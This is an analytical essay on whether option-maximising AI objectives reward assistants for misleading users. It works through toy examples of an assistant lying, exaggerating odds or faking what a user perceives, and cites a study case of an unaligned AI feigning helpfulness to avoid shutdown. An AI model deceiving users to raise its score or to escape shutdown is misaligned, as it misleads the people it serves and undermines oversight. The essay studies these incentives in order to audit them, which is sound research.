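# Whether AI assistants rewarded for expanding a user's options have an incentive to mislead the user

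## Background: assistants rewarded for what a user is able to do

An option-based objective rewards an AI assistant more when a person can bring about a wider range of outcomes, whatever the person wants. A robot with this objective gets no extra reward for bringing someone a coffee, but it does for clearing boxes out of the corridor, because the person can then fetch a coffee or leave the building. Researchers have worked on such rewards since the 2010s, mostly with simulated robots in small grid worlds. The appeal is that the assistant never has to find out what the person wants.

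What people manage to do depends partly on what they believe, and an assistant that can talk to them can change their beliefs. Rewarding the assistant for what people are able to do could therefore, in some situations, reward it for telling them things that aren't true.

### Guessing the wrong goal

The more common way to build an assistant is to have it infer a person's goal from their behaviour and then help with that goal. *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how this can go wrong with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot watches them, concludes that they want B, and opens B. A robot that tried to increase the person's options would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

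Du and colleagues also measured how often an assistant fails when it tries to guess the person's goal. In a grid simulation, a simulated person starts in the centre with a heavy block on each of the four sides, and an assistant that cannot see the goal can move the blocks. When the assistant considered two candidate goals and one of them was right, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the pair, and to 50% when the assistant treated every cell as a candidate. In the failed trials, the assistant moved a block onto the true goal, and the person walked up to the block and waited. The waiting gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. An assistant that maximised the person's options succeeded every time but took longer, 4.8 steps on average. Guessing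 is the better method when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, as Du and colleagues conclude, so the case for maximising options depends on how often the list is long or wrong.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) think that further observation may often fail to settle which goal a person has, because people's goals change and the same behaviour can fit many different goals. Their robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goal, but it still needs a human behaviour model, which describes how people act given their goals, beliefs and errors. This is a demanding requirement, and a user's beliefs can enter the reward through this model.

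### States, actions, policies and bits

These proposals use the same terms. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the person stands and which doors are open. An *action* is something the person or the assistant does in a state, and the next state depends on both of their actions and possibly on chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the simplest treatment, a *goal* is a set of states, so the goal "the person is in the kitchen" is the set of all states in which that is true. *Discounting* multiplies the value of an outcome by a fixed factor below 1 for each step of delay, so later outcomes count for less. With a factor of 0.99, a goal that the person is certain to reach in ten steps counts as about 0.90.

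Options are measured in *bits*. A person who can bring about any one of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits. For example, someone in a hall with unlocked doors to four different rooms has two bits. If an assistant unlocks doors to four more rooms, the person has three bits. Unlocking a second door to a room the person could already enter adds no bits.

Uncertain outcomes and human error both complicate counting a user's options. Heitzig and Potham want a measure that values a choice between two sure outcomes more than a choice between two coin tosses. People are also often assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always, and make fewer errors when they perceive a larger difference between the options. If people err like this, a very long menu can leave them less able to get what they want, so Heitzig and Potham's robot would stop adding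 items at some point. An assistant can also alter the differences people perceive without altering the menu.

### From a machine's own options to a person's

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a general-purpose motivation for an agent acting for itself with no particular task, as Salge and Polani (2017) recount in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Empowerment measures how strongly an agent's possible actions could determine what happens later. Formally, it is the channel capacity, in bits, between those actions and later states. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information a line can carry. Here the actions are the message sent and the later state is the message received. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and Polani give the example of an agent that prefers to have the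 option of jumping off a cliff but never jumps.

Salge and Polani then had a robot maximise a human's empowerment. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot crowds the person. When the robot is far enough away, small changes in its position don't affect the person's empowerment. These simulations were proofs of principle, and the results depended heavily on a free parameter, how far ahead the robot looks.

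Du and colleagues tested the idea with twenty people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot that could not see the flags helped them. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow, so the researchers instead gave the copilot an extra reward based on how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random continuations. This copilot learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully 33% of the time with it, compared with 17% with a copilot that lacked the extra reward. When the researchers gave the extra reward too much weight, though, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the lander controllable but stopped the player from landing.

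Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, replaced empowerment with measures of choice that a helper can estimate just by watching. One of them is entropic choice, the entropy (roughly, the spread) of the states a person's actual behaviour leads to. In their experiments, the helper assisted another program, the leader, rather than a person. In one grid, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, letting the leader reach an apple. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this is because the choice-based reward arrives at every moment, while the leader's reward arrives only when a pursuer catches it. But when the apple lay in a dead end and the helper looked only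 a short way ahead, the helper blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers little choice and the helper had no information that the leader wanted what was inside.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) scaled the approach up to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The helper maximised the influence of the human's actions on future states, given how the human actually behaves. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 points, compared with 69 when the helper acted at random and 39 when it inferred the human's reward. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the margin over random actions was much smaller, with scores of 8.4 and 6.0. The human was again simulated, this time by a program that imitates recorded play.

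Myers and colleagues also proved a link between influence and what people want. Suppose the human is Boltzmann-rational, the rewards they might have cover all states evenly, and every state is reachable. Then, if the assistant looks far enough ahead, a high influence score guarantees the human some minimum average reward. The average is over all the rewards a person might have, so the result doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person. In their counterexample, a couple decides to have a child and thereby gives up many possible holidays, so an assistant that protected the couple's options would be working against them.

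Current work has moved from measuring a person's influence to measuring their ability to attain goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goal-attainment capability, the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal if they had that goal, under a model of how they behave. Their measure of human power combines these capabilities over all possible goals and expresses the result in bits. In their test, a locked door stood between a simulated human and a target square, and the robot had no information about the target. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. Their 2026 paper derives a revised version of the measure from explicit axioms.

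Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show why the move from influence to attainment matters with an example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. Under one robot policy, seven switches respond to the person, but every route to a goal stays closed. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so they have eight options, or three bits of empowerment, per step and nine bits in total. Under a different policy, the switches are dead and every goal is attainable. The person can reach any one of the four goals at any of three moments, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories and about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the first policy, which leaves the person unable to attain any of the goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved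 that this gap can grow without limit. They therefore prefer attainment-based measures, but they don't claim that any of the measures is a safe objective by itself.

In these experiments, the helpers move blocks, hold doors and carry onions. None of them gives people information, so the good results are no evidence about honesty. This matters more now that researchers have begun training language models this way, as in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025).

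### Misinforming, withholding and manipulating

A *belief* here is the probability a person gives to a statement about the world. For example, suppose a commuter's train leaves at 9:10 from platform 6. She is sure that it leaves at 9:10, which is a true belief. If she is also sure that it leaves from platform 4, she has a *false belief* and will walk to the wrong platform, even if her judgement is otherwise good.

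False beliefs usually put people at a disadvantage. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, includes a test of whether an assistant corrects a user's mistaken belief without being asked, since a misinformed user may act against their own goals. Heitzig and Potham likewise expect that a robot with their objective would share useful information and teach people skills. That expectation looks reasonable in most situations; for example, an assistant rewarded for what the commuter can do should normally tell her about platform 6.

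To *misinform* a person is to cause them to hold a false belief through a statement or other signal. The assistant misinforms the commuter if it falsely tells her that her train leaves at 9:00, or if it sets her kitchen clock ten minutes fast.

*Withholding* is leaving a person with less information than the assistant could have given with no other downside. Suppose the assistant knows there is another train at 9:25 and doesn't mention it. This may affect the user's morning as much as a lie would. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even when every disclosed fact is true.

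Suppose the assistant truthfully says that the 9:10 is the last express of the morning, and the commuter concludes that no later train runs. Under the definition above, the assistant has misinformed the commuter, because its signal produced a false belief. Some researchers use a narrower definition. The scoring rules in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), an evaluation of how AI agents persuade and deceive one another, count only false statements of fact and exclude omissions and selective quotation. The wider definition suits option-based objectives better, because what people can do depends on what they believe, and the score does not depend on whether the statement that led to those beliefs was literally true.

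*Manipulation* is influencing a person's beliefs or wants in a way that bypasses or exploits their judgement, though its exact definition is disputed. A clear case is an assistant that waits until the commuter is exhausted and then plays on her guilt about her colleagues until she agrees to take an earlier train. This would be manipulation even if everything the assistant said were true. An assistant that misreads the timetable and tells her the wrong time misinforms her but does not manipulate her.

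That last case shows why a false statement alone is poor evidence of a bad incentive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a test with a model that trades stocks. The model can protect its gains from an illegal trade by denying the trade, but it gains nothing by confessing to one it never made. If it lies only when lying is profitable, that is evidence that the profit contributes to the lie. A model that makes false statements in both situations may just be unreliable.

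Suppose the commuter is always a few minutes late. She often misses the 9:10 train when she knows its departure time, but she catches it if she believes it leaves at 9:00. She loses ten minutes she might have used for something else, but she gets to work. Heitzig and Potham noted a related problem in 2025. Their robot might give people incorrect beliefs about one another's behaviour where correct beliefs would leave them able to achieve less. Their 2026 paper repeats the suggestion as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. The question also applies to beliefs about things other than people's behaviour. If a false belief would let a user achieve more, or keep more options open, does an assistant with an option-based objective score higher by creating it?

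## How to tell whether an objective depends on the user's beliefs

A false statement can raise an assistant's score only by changing something the score depends on. Usually, the user believes the statement and acts differently, which leads to a different state and therefore a different score. The first step in auditing an option-based objective is to change only the user's belief, leaving the building, the doors and the user's abilities as they are, and calculate the score again. If the score is the same for every belief, the assistant gains nothing at that moment by changing what the user believes. If the score changes, it may be higher for true beliefs in some cases and for false ones in others.

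A hall with two doors shows how the measures differ. The left door leads to a study and the right door to an archive, and the user stays in whichever room they enter. Both doors are unlocked, but the user thinks the archive is locked, so they always go to the study. If they knew the archive was unlocked, they would choose each room half the time, because they have business in both. The example and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

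### Drawing the route as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* represents a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, which show what affects what and never form a loop. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses three kinds of node: decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it tries to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else. For an assistant that talks to a user, the assistant's statement is the decision and its score is the utility. The user's belief, the user's action and the resulting state are structure nodes between them.

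Everitt and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both. The designers are happy for the algorithm to earn clicks by showing interesting posts, but not by polarising the user. To separate these effects, Everitt and colleagues use a *nested counterfactual*, in which the user sees the ordinary post but holds the opinion they would have held after a polarising one. If the clicks change, the opinion affects them separately from the post. The same test works for beliefs. Everything stays as it would be if the assistant had stayed silent, except that the user has the belief a statement would have produced, and we check whether the score changes.

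An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if the agent can influence its utility through that variable. This requires a path of arrows in the causal diagram from the decision through the variable to the utility. Without one, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If there is a path, the incentive exists for some probabilities and utilities but perhaps not for the actual ones, so the diagram alone can't show that an objective creates the incentive.

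In a diagram like this, the user is a fixed mechanism that turns beliefs into actions. Real users may notice what the assistant has to gain and discount what it tells them. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) therefore treats both parties as decision-makers and looks at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing policy alone. It defines an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Under this definition, the assistant has an incentive to deceive the user about a fact when three conditions hold: the user would have acted differently if the assistant had followed some policy that was worse for itself, this influence would disappear if the user could observe the fact, and the user acts differently from how they would if they did observe it.

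The paper's main example is an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and only the system knows which. It gets 10 points if a human leaves it running and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An aligned system also gains one point for helping and loses one for not helping, while the reverse is true for an unaligned system. If the human shuts down every system that doesn't help, an unaligned system scores 9 by helping and −9 by not helping. Both types therefore help, and the human never shuts anything down. A human who could see the system's type would shut it down if it were unaligned. All the conditions hold, so the system has an incentive to deceive the human about its type.

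Ward and colleagues' equilibrium definition also covers deception that doesn't raise the assistant's score. In another example, an AI system gets a point for giving a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, and no points for saying plainly whether the diamond is in the vault, so the human has to guess whether it is there. Ward and colleagues count this as an incentive to deceive. Under Everitt and colleagues' path criterion, the system has no incentive to control what the human believes, because no arrow leads from the guess to the score. The path criterion shows whether an objective rewards changing beliefs, and the equilibrium definition also identifies assistants that leave people misinformed as a by-product.

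Ward and colleagues also proved that honesty is best for the user if the assistant affects the user's utility only through the user's own decisions. The proof assumes that the user always makes the best decision given what they know. The commuter who is always a few minutes late doesn't meet this assumption, so a false departure time can help her. The theorem is also about the user's utility, which is not what an option-based score measures.

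### Channel capacity

Whether there is a path from belief to score depends on the formula for the score. For empowerment, *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) writes out the channel capacity over a single step. With a finite list of actions and logarithms to base 2, it is:

Cap(s) = max over p of Σ p(a) · p(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

The sum runs over every action a and every next state s′. p(a) is the probability of taking action a, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads from s to s′, and p(s′ | s) is the average of that probability over the actions. Without the "max", the expression is the *mutual information* between action and outcome, which is how much an observer learns about one from seeing the other. If every action leads to the same next state, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the capacity are both zero.

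The formula takes the maximum over all possible ways of choosing actions. It includes neither the user's actual way of choosing nor a model of it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the maximising behaviour is only used to score a state, not to predict what the person will do. In the hall, picking each door half the time gives the maximum, so the capacity is 1 bit whether the user thinks the archive is open or locked.

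So a capacity score for the current state gives the assistant no reason to lie about the archive, but also no reason to tell the user that the archive is open. This is a drawback, since a user who never tries the right-hand door has one option in practice.

Some versions of empowerment take the agent's information into account. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) points out that sensor information about the starting situation can only increase an agent's empowerment. The value is highest when it is calculated from outside, with perfect knowledge of the world. An assistant that scores the hall by the formula above calculates it this way, so it already assumes the user knows about the open door.

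### Entropic choice and effective empowerment

Franzmeyer and colleagues define entropic choice by what the user actually does:

EC(s) = −Σ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

P(x) is the probability that the user will be in state x after a set number of steps, given their real policy. A user who always ends up in the same place has an entropic choice of 0 bits, and one who is equally likely to end up in either of two places has 1 bit. In the hall, the user who thinks the archive is locked has an entropic choice of 0 bits. When the assistant says that it's open, the user starts to visit both rooms and the score rises to 1 bit, so in this case the objective rewards the assistant for telling the truth.

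When an assistant is present, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculate this entropy conditional on the assistant's own actions, so the assistant can't raise the score by dictating varied choices to the user. Suppose the assistant tosses a coin to decide which of two rooms to send the user to, and the user always obeys. Over many days the user visits both rooms equally often, but given what the assistant said, their destination is certain, so the score is zero.

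Effective empowerment, from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, puts the user's real behaviour into the mutual information:

EE = E[ Σ γᵗ · MI(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

MI is mutual information, aₜ is the user's action at time t, s⁺ is the state a random number of steps after t, with shorter gaps more likely, and γ is a discount factor. Myers and colleagues deliberately left out a maximum over ways of choosing actions, partly because an assistant can only collect data on what the user does, not on what a more capable user might do.

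An identity from Franzmeyer and colleagues determines whether this measure behaves like capacity or like entropic choice. When the mutual information is computed with the user's real policy instead of the maximising one, it equals entropic choice minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In the hall, no uncertainty remains, because each door leads to one room and the user stays there. Effective empowerment therefore equals entropic choice, which is 0 bits for the misinformed user and 1 bit for the informed one.

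The theorem that links effective empowerment to reward has this form:

√EE ≤ (β / e) · J

J is the human's average reward, β measures how reliably they choose the better option, and e is about 2.718. For the assistant to look far enough ahead, γ must be close enough to 1. In the proof, the Boltzmann-rational human's choices follow the true values of the actions, given how the assistant really behaves. A human with a false belief chooses by different values, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The formal set-up doesn't represent a false belief except through its effect on what the user does, because the human and robot share one description of the state and neither has separate observations.

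### Human power

Heitzig and Potham build their objective in stages and derive each stage from axioms. They start with goal-attainment capability C. It may depend only on how probable the different courses of events are. It must be zero exactly when the user has no chance of reaching the goal, 1 when the goal already holds, and less than 1 otherwise. It must also follow from the capabilities one step later. These axioms leave several formulas open, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest:

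C(s, g) = 1 if goal g holds in state s

C(s, g) = 0 if the interaction has ended without g

C(s, g) = γₕ · E[ C(s′, g) ] otherwise

The expectation is over the next state s′, and γₕ is a discount factor. Because only the probabilities of events count, true beliefs have no value of their own. If a true belief and a false one lead to the same behaviour, the capabilities are the same.

Individual power I combines the capabilities over all possible goals:

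I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The form again comes from axioms. Renaming the goals or adding one the user can't reach must not change the user's power. Power must increase when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. Power must also add up across independent situations, which requires the logarithm. With ζ = 2, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, a user who can reach either of two rooms for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If a coin toss decides the room whatever the user does, each capability is ½ and the user has log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit.

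In the hall example, suppose the possible goals are "in the study" and "in the archive", with no discounting. A user who thinks the archive is locked will reach the study if that is their goal, but won't reach the archive even if they want to. Their capabilities for the two goals are therefore 1 and 0, and I is 0 bits. Once the assistant corrects the belief, both capabilities are 1 and I is 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, and drop this requirement only to compare their measure with capacity. If "in the hall" is also a goal, correcting the belief still increases I, from 1 bit to about 1.58 bits.

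They proved that with ζ = 1, single outcomes as goals and a fully rational user, I is never lower than capacity in a one-step choice like this one. The misinformed user has a capacity of 1 bit and an I of 0, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that the user picks the action that actually gives the best chance of reaching the goal.

All these capabilities are calculated from a model of human behaviour, not from the user's real behaviour. A statement can change I only if the model predicts that people behave differently after hearing it. Heitzig and Potham allow for this by letting human behaviour depend on the state, which can record what the robot did earlier. If the designers leave beliefs out and the model assumes everyone knows which doors are open, then I is 1 bit from the start and the assistant has no reason to mention the archive. If the model overstates how readily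 people believe the assistant, the assistant will overestimate what its statements achieve. An auditor therefore has to inspect the model as well as the formula.

The role of belief is easier to see in the 2025 version of the measure, where Heitzig and Potham calculate two values for each goal. The first guides the person's choice and depends on what the person expects other people to do and on the worst that the robot's commitments still allow. The second is the probability that the person actually attains the goal, according to the robot's model of how everyone behaves. Only the second goes into the power measure. A false belief about other people affects the measure by changing what the person chooses, and the measure doesn't penalize the robot for the difference between what the person expects and what is true.

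Two more stages lead from individual power to what the assistant does. For a single user, the aggregate power P(s) is just I(s) multiplied by a constant ξ. Long-term power L then combines P over the present and all later times u:

L(sₜ) = −log₂ E[ ( Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−η·P(sᵤ)) )^ρ ]

Here γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. A larger η penalises swings in power over time, and a larger ρ penalises uncertainty about how things will turn out. The assistant then picks each action with a probability proportional to

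2^(β·Q), where Q = −log₂ E[ 2^(−L(s′)) ]

and s′ is the state after the action. This is *soft* maximisation. With β = 3, for example, the assistant takes an action whose Q is one bit higher eight times as often as the alternative. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to always taking the best action because the model or the measure may be wrong. It also means that the assistant will now and then make a statement that lowers its score, so one false statement wouldn't prove that the objective rewards lying.

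### A lie that raises some scores and not others

So far, no falsehood has scored higher than the truth on any measure. That changes if the user has a good reason to avoid one of the rooms. Suppose the user wants to print something and each room has a printer, but the one in the archive is broken. The user knows this and always goes to the study. The assistant then falsely says that both printers work, and the user believes it and starts to pick a room at random.

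After the lie, entropic choice rises from 0 to 1 bit and effective empowerment rises with it, but the user gets their pages half the time instead of every time. Both measures reward the assistant for making the user's behaviour more varied, and they rise in the same way whether the user has gained an option or lost a reason to prefer one.

The theorem about effective empowerment and reward doesn't rule this out. It assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states, so that on average the archive is worth as much as the study. Here, the archive is worthless to anyone who wants to print. Myers and colleagues note that the argument needs a correction term for other reward distributions, one that favours the states people are more likely to value. The theorem also excludes users who choose by false values, as this one does.

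Capacity and individual power both stay at 1 bit. I depends on whether the user would reach the archive if being there were their goal, and they would, both before and after the lie. The lie changes which room the user heads for, but I sums over goals regardless of which one the user has. Ignoring what people actually want removes the reward for a lie here, though it can look like a weakness of these objectives.

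This result depends on how the behaviour model describes the goals. If the goal is "have a printed page" instead of "in the study", the physical outcome is the same, since the study is where the user gets the page. But a person who wants a page and thinks both printers work will go to the wrong room half the time. The capability for that goal drops to ½, and with ζ = 2 individual power falls from 1 bit to log₂(¼ + 1), or about 0.32, so the lie now lowers the assistant's reward. All of this assumes that the user makes no errors in pursuing a goal. A false belief that makes such errors rarer can raise I, as the late commuter's case suggests.

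Both printers now work, and the user wants each room equally often, but the assistant tells them that the study is on the right and the archive on the left, so they always end up in the wrong room. They still visit both rooms equally often, so entropic choice and effective empowerment stay at 1 bit, as does capacity. Both capabilities fall to zero, and I falls without limit (or from 1.58 bits to 0 if the hall counts as a goal). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved this more generally for an interface rewired so that each goal produces the wrong outcome. The mutual information between a person's goal and the outcome stays the same, while the probability of attaining any goal drops to zero, so a measure based only on information can't distinguish a user who is in control from one who is consistently wrong.

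In each of these cases the user believes the assistant. In Ward and colleagues' framework, nobody has an incentive to signal a fact that the user observes before every decision. A user who can see that the archive printer is in pieces won't be talked into using it. The belief-only test shows what the assistant would gain if the user believed the lie, not whether the user would believe it.

### False signals to the user's senses

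Capacity looks safe from lies in these examples because it measures how actions affect the world. But Salge and Polani measured a human's empowerment as the capacity from the human's actions to the human's own sensors, and therefore to what the human perceives. Designers can also choose which perceptions count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents this choice as a matrix that selects components of the future state, and measures the capacity to those components only.

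An assistant that can alter what the user perceives can raise the capacity between the user's choices and their senses. Suppose both doors in a hall open onto the same corridor. The user's choice of door doesn't affect where they end up, so the capacity between door and location is zero. Now the user puts on a headset, and the assistant shows them a library if they took the left door and a garden if they took the right. What they see now depends on which door they took, so the capacity between door and senses is 1 bit. The user believes they can choose between two places, but both doors still lead to the same corridor.

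This works only because the false signal follows the user's actions. If the assistant showed the garden every time, the picture would carry no information about the door and the capacity would stay at zero. A false remark made beforehand, such as "the archive is locked", wouldn't help either, because the maximum is still taken over both doors. When perceptions depend on actions only through the real state of the world, they can't carry more information about the actions than that state does. The assistant gets around this limit by making the user's perceptions also depend on their actions through the false signal.

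Measuring capacity up to the whole state of the world only partly solves the problem, because the picture in the headset is part of that state. Counting only the user's location would be better. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* notes that when an agent has only location sensors, empowerment measures its influence on where it will be. The assistant must then get the location from a source it can't falsify.

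### Scores that count later states

The formulas above score one state at a time, but an assistant usually tries to maximise a total over time. Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper maximises the discounted sum of the leader's choice over the states the leader later visits. Effective empowerment and long-term power L also depend on future states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that adding up a measure over the states people visit can change which assistant policy scores highest.

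When an objective adds up capacity over time, the score can depend on what the user believes. Suppose the study has four more doors, each leading to a different room, and the archive has none. The user wants a file from the archive. If they go there, their capacity afterwards is zero. If the assistant falsely says that the archive is locked, they go to the study instead, where their capacity is 2 bits. Their capacity in the hall is 1 bit either way, so the lie raises the total by changing where they go next.

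With long-term power, the same lie lowers I in the hall, because a user who wants the archive no longer gets there, but raises I afterwards, because the study offers more. Which effect is larger depends on the discount factors, the other parameters and the human behaviour model.

The table gives each score in bits before and after the assistant speaks. Except in the last row, it covers the current state only.

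| Measure | User's behaviour in the formula | Truth: "the archive is open" | Lie: "both printers work" | Other effects of false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity up to the state of the world | Neither real nor modelled | 1 → 1, no incentive | 1 → 1, no incentive | No loss if a lie swaps the rooms |
| Capacity up to the user's senses | Neither real nor modelled | 1 → 1, no incentive | 1 → 1, no incentive | False signals that follow the user's actions can raise it |
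| Entropic choice | Real | 0 → 1, rewards the truth | 0 → 1, rewards the lie | No loss if a lie swaps the rooms |
| Effective empowerment | Real | 0 → 1, rewards the truth | 0 → 1, rewards the lie | No loss if a lie swaps the rooms |
| Individual power I | Modelled | 0 → 1, rewards the truth | 1 → 1, or a loss if printing is a goal | Large loss if a lie swaps the rooms |
| Long-term power L | Modelled | Follows I, plus effects on later states | Follows I, plus effects on later states | A lie can pay by steering the user to states with more power |

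## How to calculate whether a false belief raises the score for one user

Individual power I and long-term power L both depend on what the user believes, so an auditor has to work out whether each falsehood raises or lowers the score. To do this, the auditor compares the false statement with a true one. For each statement, the auditor writes down what the user would believe after hearing it, uses the human behaviour model to predict how the user would then pursue each possible goal, and calculates how often those actions would succeed given the actual facts.

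The calculation should compare the false statement with the most useful true statement, not with saying nothing. Suppose the user in the hall wrongly thinks the archive is locked, and the assistant says that the caretaker unlocked it this morning. If the caretaker actually unlocked it yesterday, the statement is false but still raises I from 0 bits to 1. Saying "the archive is open" raises I by the same amount, so the assistant gains nothing from the false part.

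### When no falsehood beats the truth

Take a user who makes no errors and knows how likely each course of action is to succeed. For any goal g, this user picks the policy with the highest discounted probability of reaching g, and that probability is their capability C. Now suppose the assistant gets them to believe something false, and they switch to a policy π′. They could have followed π′ before, so it can't do better than the policy they had already chosen. If V(π, g) is the real discounted probability of reaching g under policy π, then:

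C after the truth = max over π of V(π, g) ≥ V(π′, g) = C after the lie

This holds for every goal, so the assistant doesn't need to know which one the user has. Because the user's present power, I, can rise only if at least one capability rises, no lie gives this user more present power than the truth does. The argument works for any value of ζ.

This is a version of the classic theorem that the value of information is never negative for a single rational decision-maker. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) starts from that theorem.

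The inequality still allows a lie to score the same as the truth, though. If the lie is about something the user never acts on, the scores are equal, and a softly maximising assistant will tell the lie as often as the truth.

The argument also assumes that the lie changes only the user's beliefs and that none of the goals are about those beliefs. If a state includes what the user believes, one possible goal is to believe "I passed the exam." A user who failed can reach that goal if the assistant lies, but not if it tells the truth.

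Real users make errors even when they know all the facts, and most assistants maximise a score that also counts later periods. Either of these can let an assistant raise its score by lying to the user.

### Exaggerating to a user who makes errors

As an illustration, suppose a user may want to reach either the sales department or the repairs department of a firm, and each has its own phone line. Calling the right line gets them through with probability 0.8. Calling the wrong line works with probability 0.4, because the staff there sometimes transfer the call. The user is Boltzmann-rational with parameter β = 5, and ζ is 2. If d is the difference the user perceives between the two lines' chances of success, the user calls the right one with probability

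1 / (1 + e^(−β·d))

If the assistant tells the truth, d is 0.4 and the user picks the right line with probability 0.881. This gives:

C = 0.881 × 0.8 + 0.119 × 0.4 ≈ 0.752

I = log₂(2 × 0.752²) ≈ 0.18 bits

Now the assistant exaggerates and says that the right line works 95% of the time and the wrong one 5%. The user perceives a difference of 0.9 and picks the right line with probability 0.989. The lines themselves work as before, so:

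C = 0.989 × 0.8 + 0.011 × 0.4 ≈ 0.796

I = log₂(2 × 0.796²) ≈ 0.34 bits

The exaggeration gains 0.16 bits. If "hasn't called yet" also counts as a goal, the gain shrinks to about 0.09 bits but doesn't disappear.

Within the model, this lie helps the user by raising their chance of getting through from about 75% to 80%, whichever department they want. However, the model covers only the first call, so an auditor who relies on it will miss a harm that can follow. If the repairs line is engaged, a user who believes the sales line works only 5% of the time may give up, even though calling it would have had a 40% chance of success.

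The gain depends heavily on how reliable the user is. This table repeats the illustration for other values of β.

| β | I after the truth | I after the exaggeration | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.29 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.36 | less than 0.001 |

The incentive to lie is largest for users with an intermediate β, who respond to what the assistant says but still make many mistakes. Users with a high β already pick the right line almost every time, so a lie can barely improve their choices, and users with β = 0 pick at random whatever the assistant says.

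Whether exaggeration raises the score also depends on what kind of errors the model assumes. Heitzig and Potham's examples use either Boltzmann-rational people or *ε-greedy* ones, who choose wrongly with a fixed probability ε. An ε-greedy user errs just as often when the options are far apart as when they are close, so exaggerating the difference does not raise the score. Two teams could therefore use the same formula for power and the same facts about the phone lines, and get different answers about whether their assistant has a reason to exaggerate. I don't think the formula can settle this, so someone has to find out how people's error rates change with the differences they perceive.

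An assistant can still have a reason to lie when the user's error rate is fixed. The commuter who is always a few minutes late makes the same error every morning, and a false departure time cancels it out. The truth-wins argument fails for her, as it does for users who make random errors, because she knows the facts and still doesn't follow the best policy. A false belief can therefore move her closer to that policy.

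The assistant could also get the gain honestly. If a user's β is 5, stretching the perceived difference from 0.4 to 0.9 has the same effect on their choice as telling the truth would if their β were 11.25. Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the state, which rewards the robot for bringing about situations in which people choose more carefully. An assistant that labels the two lines clearly, or waits until the user isn't in a hurry, may therefore gain as much as one that exaggerates. If the behaviour model uses the same β everywhere, only exaggeration raises the score, and these honest methods add nothing.

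### Denying that options exist

The same kind of error can make a long menu worse than a short one. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that chooses how many options, k, to offer a Boltzmann-rational person. Each option attains a different goal for certain. For a person with a given goal, one option is worth 1 and the other k − 1 are worth 0, so they pick the right one with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

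All k goals have the same capability, which gives

I = log₂ k + ζ·log₂ C

The first term grows as the menu gets longer, and the second falls because the person errs more often. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six options. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as it could, because the capacity calculation leaves out the person's errors.

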